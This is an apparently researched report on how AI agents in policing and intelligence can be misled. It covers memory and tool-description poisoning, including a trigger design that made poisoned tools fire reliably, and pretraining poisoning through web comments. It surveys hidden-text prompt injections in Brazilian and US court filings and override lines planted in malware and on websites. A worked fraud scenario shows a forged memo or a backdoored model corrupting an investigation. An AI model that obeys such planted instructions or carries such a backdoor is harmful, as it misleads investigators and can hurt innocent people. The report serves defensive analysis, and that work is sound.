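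In 2024, Chen and colleagues published AgentPoison, an early demonstration of memory poisoning. According to *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), it plants examples of harmful behaviour in an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base. When a question contains a trigger, the agent retrieves these examples and uses them as a guide. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports that the attack had a high success rate with few poisoned entries, and that the agent otherwise behaved normally. A more recent attack, Sleeper Attack, leaves material in an agent's memory that stays dormant until a later question activates it.

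A delay like this makes the cause hard to find. The detective who sees a strange answer in March would have to suspect a note from January, and then work out which January document produced it. Ge warns that a compromised agent may also keep writing poisoned entries as it works. The worm in *AgentWorm*, which stayed in agents' startup files, relied on a similar weakness.

Poisoned text can also persist in the descriptions of an agent's tools. A description is a short text in which the supplier explains what the tool does and when to use it, and it is the model's main source of information about the tool. Software places these descriptions in the context window so that the model can choose among the tools. Many agents now connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, so the supplier of one tool can add text to the context window even while the model works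 on an unrelated task.

Zhou and colleagues tested how long this influence lasts. They describe an attack as ε-persistent over a task of T steps if, at every step t,

φ(Cₜ) = 1 ⟹ P(aₜ = Tₘ | Cₜ) ≥ ε

Here Cₜ is the context at step t, φ(Cₜ) is 1 when the attacker's trigger condition is met, aₜ is the tool the model chooses, and Tₘ is the attacker's harmful tool. Whenever the condition is met, early or late, the model picks the harmful tool with a probability of at least ε.

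Simple tool poisoning did badly by this standard. In a 20-step task, Zhou and colleagues disguised a harmful tool as a translation program and described a condition under which the agent should use it. They varied the step at which the condition occurred and ran each version 20 times. A model with 7 billion parameters never chose the tool, and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family chose it only in some early steps. The models seemed to stop detecting the condition as the context grew longer.

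The researchers then started the smaller model's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the condition, and the model chose the harmful tool about 90% of the time or more at every step. It had evidently been able to follow the poisoned description, but had failed to connect it with what it was reading. Zhou and colleagues then designed triggers that prompt the model to write such words itself, and report that the attack worked in seven multi-step scenarios and on different models. An agency therefore shouldn't count on long tasks to weaken an attack.

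A suspect would rarely get to write a tool description for the police. A hostile intelligence service might, if it could compromise a software supplier. A suspect could also do so if the fraud unit connected the container firm's own accounting program to its agent, because the instructions found with that program would become a tool description written by the people under investigation.

### The open web as a poisoned source

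Agents that collect open-source intelligence search a web where anyone can publish, and the models inside them have usually learned from the same web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could use other people's websites, through their comment sections. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment would reach a training set by multiplying three figures. About 3.4% of sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for quality and language:

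0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed, so placing 250 poisoned pages in a training set would take nearly 190,000 attempts, which automated posting software could manage. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments on saved pages and used the filters of a single open project, so the figure for a commercial developer could be very different. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish study, so 250 of them might not be enough to plant anything.

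They then tested whether such text could change a model's opinions by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what happened with the command-running backdoor. A slight general preference may be easier to train away than a specific response to a specific trigger. On this evidence, a government that fills the web with propaganda would have little effect on models' opinions through pretraining alone, although models this small are weak evidence about commercial ones.

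Planted data can reach an agent more directly through search, which probably explains much of the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their real purpose is to influence AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the claims, and 56 linked to the network's articles.

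*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much less disinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. These references tended to appear in answers to questions that reliable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers blame gaps in coverage more than successful manipulation.

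The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already spreading, and one of its three prompts for each claim imitated a user who wanted help spreading it. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it overstates what an ordinary user would see. The Harvard study is a better guide to ordinary use, though it asked only 13 questions. Links to recent articles suggest that the chatbots found the material through live search, so neither audit is good evidence that the network has changed what models learn in training.

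Gaps in coverage matter to intelligence services because their analysts often ask about villages, militias and small companies that reliable outlets rarely mention. An attacker can look for these gaps and fill them with planted stories, and the same story on 150 sites may look like independent confirmation. The maintenance company is also easy to lie about, because its own website may be the only page that describes what it does.

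### Comparing the targets

Researchers know more about how to plant poisoned data than about how to find and remove it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these links had been tested directly, and few of the safeguards gave strong protection. The entries below on detection and repair are therefore rough judgments, and they assume that the agency keeps records of what its agent read and wrote.

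| Target | Access the attacker needs | How long the poison lasts | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web pages that the developer will collect | Until the developer replaces the model, though later training may weaken it | Very hard without knowing the trigger | Very hard for a customer, who can only switch models |
| Fine-tuning data | Files in the agency's training set, and often the answers paired with them | Until the agency retrains the model | Hard, but the agency can inspect the data | Moderate: retrain the original model on clean data |
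| Search store | A document that the agency will seize or collect | As long as the document stays in the index | Moderate: the text is readable, but one among millions | Easy once found: remove it from the index and keep the evidence copy |
| Live web search | A website, or a comment section on someone else's | As long as the page or a copy is online | Moderate for well-covered subjects, hard for obscure ones | Partial: block the site, although copies may appear elsewhere |
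| Agent memory | Any text that the agent may turn into a note | Until someone deletes the note | Hard if notes don't record their sources | Moderate: delete the note and check later work that used it |
| Tool descriptions | Control over a tool or its supplier | As long as the tool stays connected, though simple attacks fade during long tasks | Fairly easy: descriptions are short and few | Easy to disconnect the tool, harder to undo what it did |

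## Have such attacks been seen in policing, intelligence or the courts?

No police force or intelligence service appears to have publicly confirmed that planted text or poisoned data misled one of its AI agents. But people have tried such attacks on courts and on software that examines malware, and thousands of web pages contain instructions for any AI system that reads them. Almost all the known attempts were crude, and none is known to have changed the outcome of a case.

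### Police forces and intelligence services

The closest thing to official evidence is the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (March 2026), which warns US state and local governments that attackers are already testing injections to steal sensitive information and get into systems. The examples in Help Net Security's report on the warning are proofs of concept, so they don't show that anyone has successfully attacked a police force.

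The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because a successful attack is unlikely to become public. An intelligence service that discovered one would have good reason to hide it, since announcing it would reveal to the attacker what had worked and what material the service had collected. A police force might have to tell the defence if the case went to trial, but many investigations never get that far.

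The agency would also have to notice the attack. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), a technical note from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, distinguishes leaks from manipulated behaviour. A filter can catch many leaks by checking for things like passwords or sealed names. But a summary contaminated by a hidden instruction can still appear impartial, with nothing in it for a filter to detect.

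Bayes' rule shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that at least one agency has been hit, and thinks a hit would have a 10% chance of becoming public. (Both figures are invented.) After hearing of no case, their belief should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

so the silence has lowered it by only two percentage points. If a hit had an 80% chance of becoming public, the same silence would lower the belief to about 8%.

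Attackers may also have had few agents to attack, which could explain the lack of cases. Agencies have announced more agents than they are known to use.

### A film in a police report

Stray material has already entered a draft police report by accident. Police in Heber City, Utah, were trying out software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings when one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Fox 13, a Salt Lake City television station. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had apparently treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident.

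The case shows how easily anyone near the camera can get words into a report, although nobody planted the dialogue here and an officer could hardly miss the mistake. If a suspect said loudly that another man had been holding the knife, the draft might record this as something the officer had established. The officer would have less reason to question that statement than one about a frog.

Other AI failures in policing also had no outside attacker. In another accident, West Midlands Police relied on a football match that an AI tool had invented. OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes a criminal investigation into a Derbyshire officer who allegedly used AI to create evidential material in several cases. If the allegation is true, the officer responsible for collecting the evidence corrupted it, and defences against planted text would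 not have helped.

### Hidden text in Brazilian petitions

Courts are a fairly close comparison for police work because they also have to read documents from people who want a particular result. In May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a petition that contained white text on a white background. The text told any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other instructions.

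The court used Galileu, an AI tool developed by a regional labour court in southern Brazil and now used by labour courts nationally. The AI Incident Database reproduces the developer's own statement in translation under *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). According to that statement, Galileu found the hidden passages while processing the petition, displayed a prominent alert and kept the planted text out of its analysis, and the judge then examined the passages himself before deciding what to do about them.

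A Brazilian court fined lawyers 10% of the claim, or about $16,000, for prompt injection in a court filing, according to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. Two lawyers had signed the petition, Lerer reports in *When Text Became a Weapon*.

Galileu blocked this attempt. The attempt is well established because a judge checked the text. The evidence about Galileu is less independent because it comes from the court that developed the system. It also isn't known whether the text would have worked if Galileu had let it through.

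The instruction makes more sense if its main target was software used by the employer's lawyers, not the judge's tool, because contesting a claim is the defendant's job. The court considered both possibilities and concluded that the lawyers who wrote it meant to influence any AI system on either side. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, thinks opposing lawyers are generally more likely than a judge to put someone else's document through AI software. Similarly, an instruction that a fraudster wrote for a bank or an auditor could mislead a police AI agent that reads it.

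Other cases soon followed the one in Parauapebas. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), by CIJMG, a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, had warned judges about hidden prompts on 5 May, about a week before the ruling. It noted that there were still few decisions on the subject, and argued that the practice could amount to the crime of procedural fraud.

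By early June there were reports of hidden commands in filings to those same courts, according to OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026). That month the bar association in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer it was investigating over hidden commands in a petition, as Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports. In July a labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected another hidden prompt, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

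These later cases are less well documented. AI wrote the summaries in the OECD's entries, and the Rondônia lawyer was only under investigation when the bar suspended him. Still, reports from four states within about two months suggest that the first case wasn't isolated. The reports don't show that the practice was spreading, because courts probably started looking for hidden text after the first case made the news.

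These are also all cases that somebody caught. A PDF or word-processor file normally records the colour and size of its text, so software can find white letters on a white page quite easily. An instruction in ordinary black type, on page 60 of an annex and phrased as a note to a colleague, would be much harder to find, and any such attempts that succeeded are missing from this list.

### Elliott v New York Bariatric Group

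In the best-known American case, Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, hid white text in documents he filed with the Connecticut Superior Court. The court didn't use AI to review filings. In the hidden text, which the law firm Alston & Bird has published, he asked any AI model to agree with the filing and help overturn a clerk's refusal of one of his motions. The letters were 3 points high, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

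Judge Walter Spader found the injected text because he was reading on paper and noticed unusual white space, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). Bush and Gray believe his order of 6 August 2026 is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order at length. Elliott claimed he was auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, because some orders against him contained only the word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his motions. But he hid text again after the court warned him about it, and once more on the morning of the hearing. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader didn't find his explanation credible.

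The hidden text affected no ruling and had no chance of working on the judge. Spader punished Elliott anyway, because the text could have misled any reader who did use AI, including the other side's lawyers. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically and required him to file on paper, where white text does not show.

Spader also noticed that Connecticut's rules don't cover someone who corrupts what another person's AI reads. They require people who use AI to check its output, which is meant to catch invented precedents. He therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. He listed witness statements and expert reports, which are common in police files, among the documents that could carry such text.

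### Malware with a message for the analyst

Malware analysts sometimes give a suspicious program to a language model and ask what it does, which lets the program's author put instructions to the model in the program. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample, named Skynet by its author, that contained text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

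Check Point tested the text on two OpenAI models of the time, o3 and GPT-4.1, and it didn't work on either. Someone had uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a public site that scans suspicious files, and parts of it looked unfinished. The program was probably an experiment rather than an attack on a particular analyst.

In December 2025 Koi Security reported on a package that people were downloading from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular code-checking tool and stole settings from the user's computer. One line was an instruction to forget all previous knowledge and accept that the code was legitimate. The line had no function in the program, so it was presumably meant for AI scanners. Koi Security didn't show that it had fooled any.

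Scammers have tried something similar on AI systems that check advertisements. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques for planting instructions on websites. Unit 42 described one case it found as the first observed use of an injection to get past an AI ad reviewer. An ad reviewer resembles a police tool that triages seized files, because both assess material whose author may want the tool to misclassify it.

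These cases are technically closer to digital forensics than the court filings, but they provide less evidence of harm. In Nakajima's laboratory tests, planted text made forensic agents hide evidence. No comparable result from a real investigation is publicly known.

### What people plant on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Google first looked for familiar injection phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. The extra steps were necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

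Many of the genuine instructions were harmless pranks, such as telling an AI system to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, while others wanted AI systems to recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete files on a user's machine. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to work, and the data-theft example it published was evidently a site owner's experiment.

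Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published methods in 2025 for stealing data that anyone could have copied. But when it repeated the search on several snapshots, it found that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would about triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3).

That projection is weakly supported because Google published no count of malicious pages. The rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. One site with many such pages can also change the count. Khodayari and colleagues searched an earlier snapshot and found a single template on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

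In the same week, the security company Forcepoint also published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live sites with planted instructions. One gave any agent with access to a user's account step-by-step instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others told the AI to hand over secret keys, delete what looked like a backup folder, or credit a particular blogger.

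Sewani concludes that people are using the technique in attacks, and that the similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. His examples don't quite support this. One page contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking contest, so it could be a contest puzzle. Another instruction is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani thinks is a disguise but could be an accurate description. People could also have arrived at similar wording without shared tools, because the best-known phrases have appeared in hundreds of articles.

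Both companies found planted text, but neither found an agent that had obeyed it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But both searches depended on familiar phrases, and Google's left out most social media, so they would probably miss carefully worded text that a foreign intelligence service had planted on a few pages one agency was likely to open.

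### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started to market prompt injection tools. The security company Proofpoint has watched people on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise them, with some offered by subscription, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). Underhill (2026) reported on the trend in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

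An advertisement on a criminal forum is poor evidence that the product works, because the sellers want customers and those customers can't easily complain to anyone. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such attacks. The trade still matters because it could let people with a motive but no technical skill carry out attacks. The director of the maintenance company in the container case has a strong motive to mislead the police, but he probably doesn't know how to write text that gets past a current model. If a subscription gave him text that someone else had tested, he would only have to put it in his emails.

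In 2026, AI agents tried to hack US and Canadian government websites (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites*, 2026). This is a separate problem, because apparently no outsider had hijacked those agents.

### Have agencies been hit?

An agency that collects web pages on a large scale has almost certainly collected planted instructions already. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl and confirmed such instructions on 9,676 of them, or about eight per million. The rate would vary a lot between real collections, because all of these pages were on only 285 hosts.

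Most of this text would do an agency little harm. Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions, and visitors had left about 2% in places such as comment sections. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. The models tested also rarely followed such instructions, so the most likely result is an occasional spoiled summary.

People have probably tried to mislead police software too, although this is a guess based on motive. Elliott hid instructions without knowing whether anyone at the court used AI, and only a civil claim was at stake. Someone facing prison has far more to gain, and governments have announced that police will use AI on seized files.

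Those attempts may take years to come to light. A fraudster who started planting text in 2026 might not have his laptop seized until 2028. Smith points out that most documents in a legal dispute were written before anyone expected one, when the writer had no reason to include text aimed at a reviewer's software. The risk is in material written once a dispute is expected. The same should be true of seized mail servers, so most of the evidence that police now hold is probably free of such text.

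It seems unlikely that an attack has yet changed the course of a police investigation, mainly because few forces are known to use agents on live cases. But it can't be ruled out, because an attack can corrupt the answer of even a one-step summariser.

It is hard to estimate even roughly how often such attacks have targeted intelligence services. These services may use more capable AI agents than they admit, and their adversaries include other governments. The people in the known cases used white text, stock phrases and, in Elliott's case, a greeting to the judge. Those cases provide very little evidence of how often skilled attackers have tried or succeeded.

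## How does one compromise spread through an investigation or assessment?

Investigators and analysts usually work from somebody else's summary because they don't have time to reread all the originals. A false document can therefore influence people who have never opened it, sometimes long after the agent first read it.

### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle with five stages. In the direction stage, a minister, commander or senior official decides what the service needs to find out. Collection is the gathering of raw material, such as intercepted calls or web pages. Processing makes that material usable, for instance by translating, transcribing or sorting it. In the analysis stage, analysts work out what the material means. In the dissemination stage, the service delivers their conclusions to the people who asked, and those people's next questions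 start the cycle again. Real work is less orderly, but the stages are useful for tracing how far an error spreads.

Police forces use much the same cycle for their own intelligence, and a criminal investigation follows a similar course. A detective chooses lines of enquiry, officers seize or request material, staff make it searchable, the detective assesses it, and a file goes to the prosecutor. The biggest difference is that a defendant can challenge a police file in court, whereas the subject of an intelligence report usually never learns that it exists.

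The fraud unit's agent takes part in all five stages. The detective directed it on Monday by asking where the investors' money went. After that it partly directed itself, because each result determined what it looked for next. A false result on Monday can therefore change the rest of the week's investigation.

### A false memo on the mail server

Suppose a year before the raid, the director of the maintenance company emails the container firm's owner a memo that appears to come from an outside accountant. It claims that the maintenance company's former bookkeeper issued false invoices without the director's knowledge and kept the money. The bookkeeper did nothing wrong. The memo contains no instructions for an AI system. The agent retrieves it on Monday along with the real invoices.

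| Stage | What changes | Who could notice | What the unit can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The agent starts looking for the bookkeeper and loses interest in the director | The detective, if she reads the list of searches | Everything, by restarting the search |
| Collection | The agent asks the tax authority for the bookkeeper's records, and another force whether it knows her | The recipients, though the requests look routine | The unit can withdraw the requests, but both recipients have her name |
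| Processing | The agent writes a note that an accountant traced the false invoices to her, and leaves out the memo's document number | Only someone who compares the notes with the documents | The unit can delete the note and anything based on it |
| Analysis | Friday's draft presents her as the main suspect and the director as a victim | The detective, if she asks who the accountant is | The detective can rewrite the draft |
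| Dissemination | The prosecutor receives the report, and officers search the bookkeeper's home | The prosecutor, the bookkeeper and her lawyer | The unit can withdraw the report, but the search has already happened |

A phone call to the accountant on Monday would have exposed the lie with almost no effort. By Friday, the detective has less reason to call because the story has become more convincing. When she opens the memo cited in the draft, she finds that it did come from the firm's server and does support the sentence that cites it.

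The memo also changes how an agent interprets genuine evidence. Without the memo, the tax filings cast doubt on the maintenance company because they showed that it had no staff or premises. An agent that believes the memo can read the same filings as proof that the bookkeeper was inventing work that the company never did.

### A model that ignores one company

Now suppose every document is genuine and the fault is in the model. The force has fine-tuned it on old fraud files, and a backdoor makes it treat anything that mentions the maintenance company as unimportant.

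The detective asks the same question on Monday, and the search software, which is separate from the model, returns the same invoices. But the model doesn't open the company's website or look up its director. The model's notes cover the owner's salary, the office lease and the advertising budget. On Wednesday it starts a new session from those notes, so the company drops out of the enquiry. The draft it writes on Friday accounts for two thirds of the investors' money and describes the rest as running costs. The detective checks the eleven documents cited in the draft and finds nothing wrong with them.

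A forensic accountant who added up the payments from the bank statements would notice the gap, but another agent running on the same model might miss it. If the detective asked the agent to check its own draft, or asked another force to repeat the search with the same product, either check would probably reproduce the error and appear to confirm the result.

The original evidence is intact, so the unit can repeat the work with a different model, although by then the director may have moved the money. Deciding which other cases to reopen is harder. This backdoor affects only one company, but the unit wouldn't know that when it found the fault. Lawyers in every case the model had handled could reasonably ask about the fault.

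After a Derbyshire officer was accused of using AI to create evidence, the Crown Prosecution Service had to contact defence teams and courts that the officer's conduct may have affected, as Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*. Thorne reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that several rape convictions are under review, although the officer has not been charged. A compromised model that a whole force relied on would have handled far more case files than one officer could.

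### Actions that nobody can take back

An attack through the agent's actions could leave Friday's report entirely accurate. Suppose that on Monday, planted text makes the agent leak the complainant's name to the director's website and ask another police force about an honest competitor. The agent then returns to the detective's question and does the rest of the week's work correctly.

All the immediate damage happens during collection. The detective could find it in the agent's record of outgoing requests, but she has no reason to look there if the report is good. The other force receives many similar requests, so it may not question this one. Only the director can see what reached his server.

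The unit can tell the other force to disregard the request, but it can't undo the disclosure of the complainant's name to the director. At most, it can warn the complainant, and only if someone discovers the leak. The director also learns from the leak that the police have found the old complaint. He may destroy papers or move money before officers reach him, which would limit the evidence the unit can collect in later weeks. The final report could then be accurate about the available evidence and still miss much of the fraud.

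### One source that looks like three

The false claim in the memo becomes more dangerous once other people store it. When the agent asked another force about the bookkeeper, it said she was suspected of issuing false invoices. An officer there had no information about her but saved the enquiry as an intelligence record. On Thursday the agent searches a shared police database for her name and finds that record.

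Friday's draft can now cite an accountant's memo, an earlier finding in the unit's own notes, and intelligence held by another force. All three come from the director's email, but they look like separate sources. Analysts call this circular reporting, or false corroboration.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the detective starts with a 2% belief that the bookkeeper is guilty, which is odds of 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that each report is four times likelier to appear if she is guilty than if she is innocent. If *k* reports are independent, the new odds are

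odds = (1/49) × 4ᵏ

With three independent reports, the odds are 64 to 49, which is a probability of 64/113, or about 57%. If all three derive from a single report, only that report counts, so the odds fall to 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 8%.

The copies add no evidence because, once the agent has read the memo, it will write the note and send the enquiry whether or not the bookkeeper is guilty. Treating ten copies as independent evidence would raise the probability of her guilt above 99.99%, even though they all come from one document. If the detective learns that the director forged the memo to protect himself, her estimate should return to about 2%, because he would have written it about an innocent bookkeeper too.

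Most people find a claim more convincing when it seems to come from several places. Circular reporting, in which one source is mistaken for several, is much older than AI, but a language model makes it harder to spot because it rewords what it reads. An analyst would be suspicious of three identical paragraphs, whereas a memo, a two-line note and a database entry with different wording look like the work of three people.

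### Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies

If the detective discovers that the memo is forged and removes it from the search store, the agent's note, the draft and the other force's record all remain. The tax authority still has a request naming the bookkeeper, and the prosecutor still has the report. A search for the memo's wording would miss most of these, because each version uses different words.

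Truong-Le and colleagues treat recovery as a separate stage of an attack on an agent, which may require measures such as cleaning up the agent's memory and notifying those downstream. The unit can notify them only if it knows who received the claim, and those recipients may have passed it on. Another force may also decide to keep its record, since the fraud unit did make the enquiry it describes.

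Even a correction that reaches everyone can fail later. If the other force files it as a separate entry, an agent that searches for the bookkeeper's name next year may retrieve the accusation without the correction. A clerk who pulled a paper folder would at least have found both documents in it.

Sharing does give more people a chance to notice the mistake. The tax authority, for example, might know that the accountant in the memo doesn't exist. But it will have no reason to check if the request gives only the conclusion and leaves out the accountant's name.

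### What human reviewers miss

Automation bias makes human review of AI output, which agencies generally promise, a weaker safeguard than it appears. This bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output and to look less carefully for evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable gauges contradicted it.

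The detective in the fraud unit could make either kind of mistake. If she accepts the memo's story, she is like the students who followed bad advice. If the model leaves out the maintenance company, she is like the students who received no alert, but the omission is harder for her to notice because the missing information is somewhere among 4 million documents instead of on a gauge in front of her.

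In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were members of the public, and the students in the older study weren't pilots, so neither experiment shows how often detectives or analysts would make these mistakes.

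Inspectors found a related problem in real police use of facial recognition. Some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. This is partly a training problem, so it is easier to fix than a bias that persists when people know the rules.

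Reviewers may also become less able to catch mistakes over time. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* describes a report by London Assembly member Marina Ahmad. She argues that officers become experts partly by going through evidence themselves, so recruits who leave this to AI may never learn enough to challenge its answers. Her argument is plausible, but it is a prediction.

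Checking also takes up time the software was supposed to save. Thorne points out that a force loses part of the benefit if someone has to verify every significant claim against the original evidence. Even checking every claim in a report wouldn't reveal what the report leaves out.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police provides the best-documented British example of a false statement from AI passing through police review. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that Microsoft Copilot had invented the match. This was an error rather than an attack, and nobody is known to have planted anything, but a planted falsehood could have passed through review the same way.

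In November 2025 Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The local safety advisory group, in which the council, police and others discuss the safety of events, advised that no away fans should attend. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes how the police had supported that advice. It is a letter of preliminary findings from Cooke, who was then the chief inspector of constabulary.

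The force's written report for the group's meeting on 24 October cited a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. A senior officer prepared the report and the force's leadership approved it, but nobody removed the claim.

The invented match helped to defend the ban, but there is no good evidence that it caused the ban. The group had already advised a ban on 16 October, after a spoken briefing that did not include the match. The match appeared eight days later, in a report that the group's chair wanted to use to reconsider the question from scratch. Some accounts give the match too large a role, such as PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, which claims in its headline that the policy decision was "based on AI making stuff up".

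It was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and he didn't attribute the others to AI. The report said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam the year before. Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The force's own records of its briefing put the number at about 2,000, and the Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. They thought the 5,000 came from their comments about a different match, in Paris.

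Several of these claims spread as the bookkeeper's story did. A senior commander made some of them in a letter on 10 October, and the report of 24 October repeated them. An officer told inspectors that the force had then based its main media messages on the report. Nobody could trace the claims back to their origin, because the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the originals.

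Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments, with officers too readily accepting material that fitted their expectations. This may explain the failure better than automation bias does, because an invented match that contradicted the force's view would probably have received more scrutiny. The finding also suggests that an attacker could get planted material past a reviewer by making it support a conclusion the reviewer already favours.

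The force's internal review failed. Some of the material had never gone through its intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Scrutiny from outside the force worked better. The Sunday Times obtained a copy of a police document, apparently this report, and asked the Dutch police about it, and they didn't recognise parts of the account. Outsiders can't check an intelligence assessment this way if it stays secret.

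The force also struggled to find out where the match had come from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the cause was "social media scraping". In January he blamed a Google search and said the force did not use AI. He then wrote to apologise after learning that someone had used Copilot. The force took more than a month to identify the tool behind a single search, even though it knew Parliament was watching.

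The IOPC announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers, and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### The case for careful delegation

West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report instead recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks on intelligence that AI helped produce.

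A complete ban would be hard to justify as a general rule, because intelligence work is already a form of delegation, as Martin argues in the CIA's journal. A minister can't personally check an analyst's reading of an intercepted call, so he or she has to rely on it. If that reliance is acceptable, reliance on software could be too, under suitable conditions.

It is reasonable to rely on an analyst when she can name her sources, explain how confident she is, and answer questions months later about what she did, and when her supervisor knows how often she has been right. The Copilot search met none of these conditions, at least by the time its output reached the report.

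Software might do better than people at preserving the reasoning behind a conclusion. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternative explanations an analyst considered, and the source biases she weighed, aren't passed on with her finished document. It argues that well-designed AI tools could record each step, so that readers receive the analysis itself and not just a summary. Such a record would have shown the detective that three apparent sources came from one email.

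When someone is trying to deceive an agent, other copies of the same model offer little protection because they all have the same weaknesses. A deceived analyst, by contrast, may have colleagues who see through the deception. A record of the agent's reasoning is also poor protection if the agent writes it after an attacker has taken control. Agents therefore need checks that don't depend on the same model, and delegating to them is safest when a person can verify the result without repeating the work.

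### Arrest, disclosure and trial

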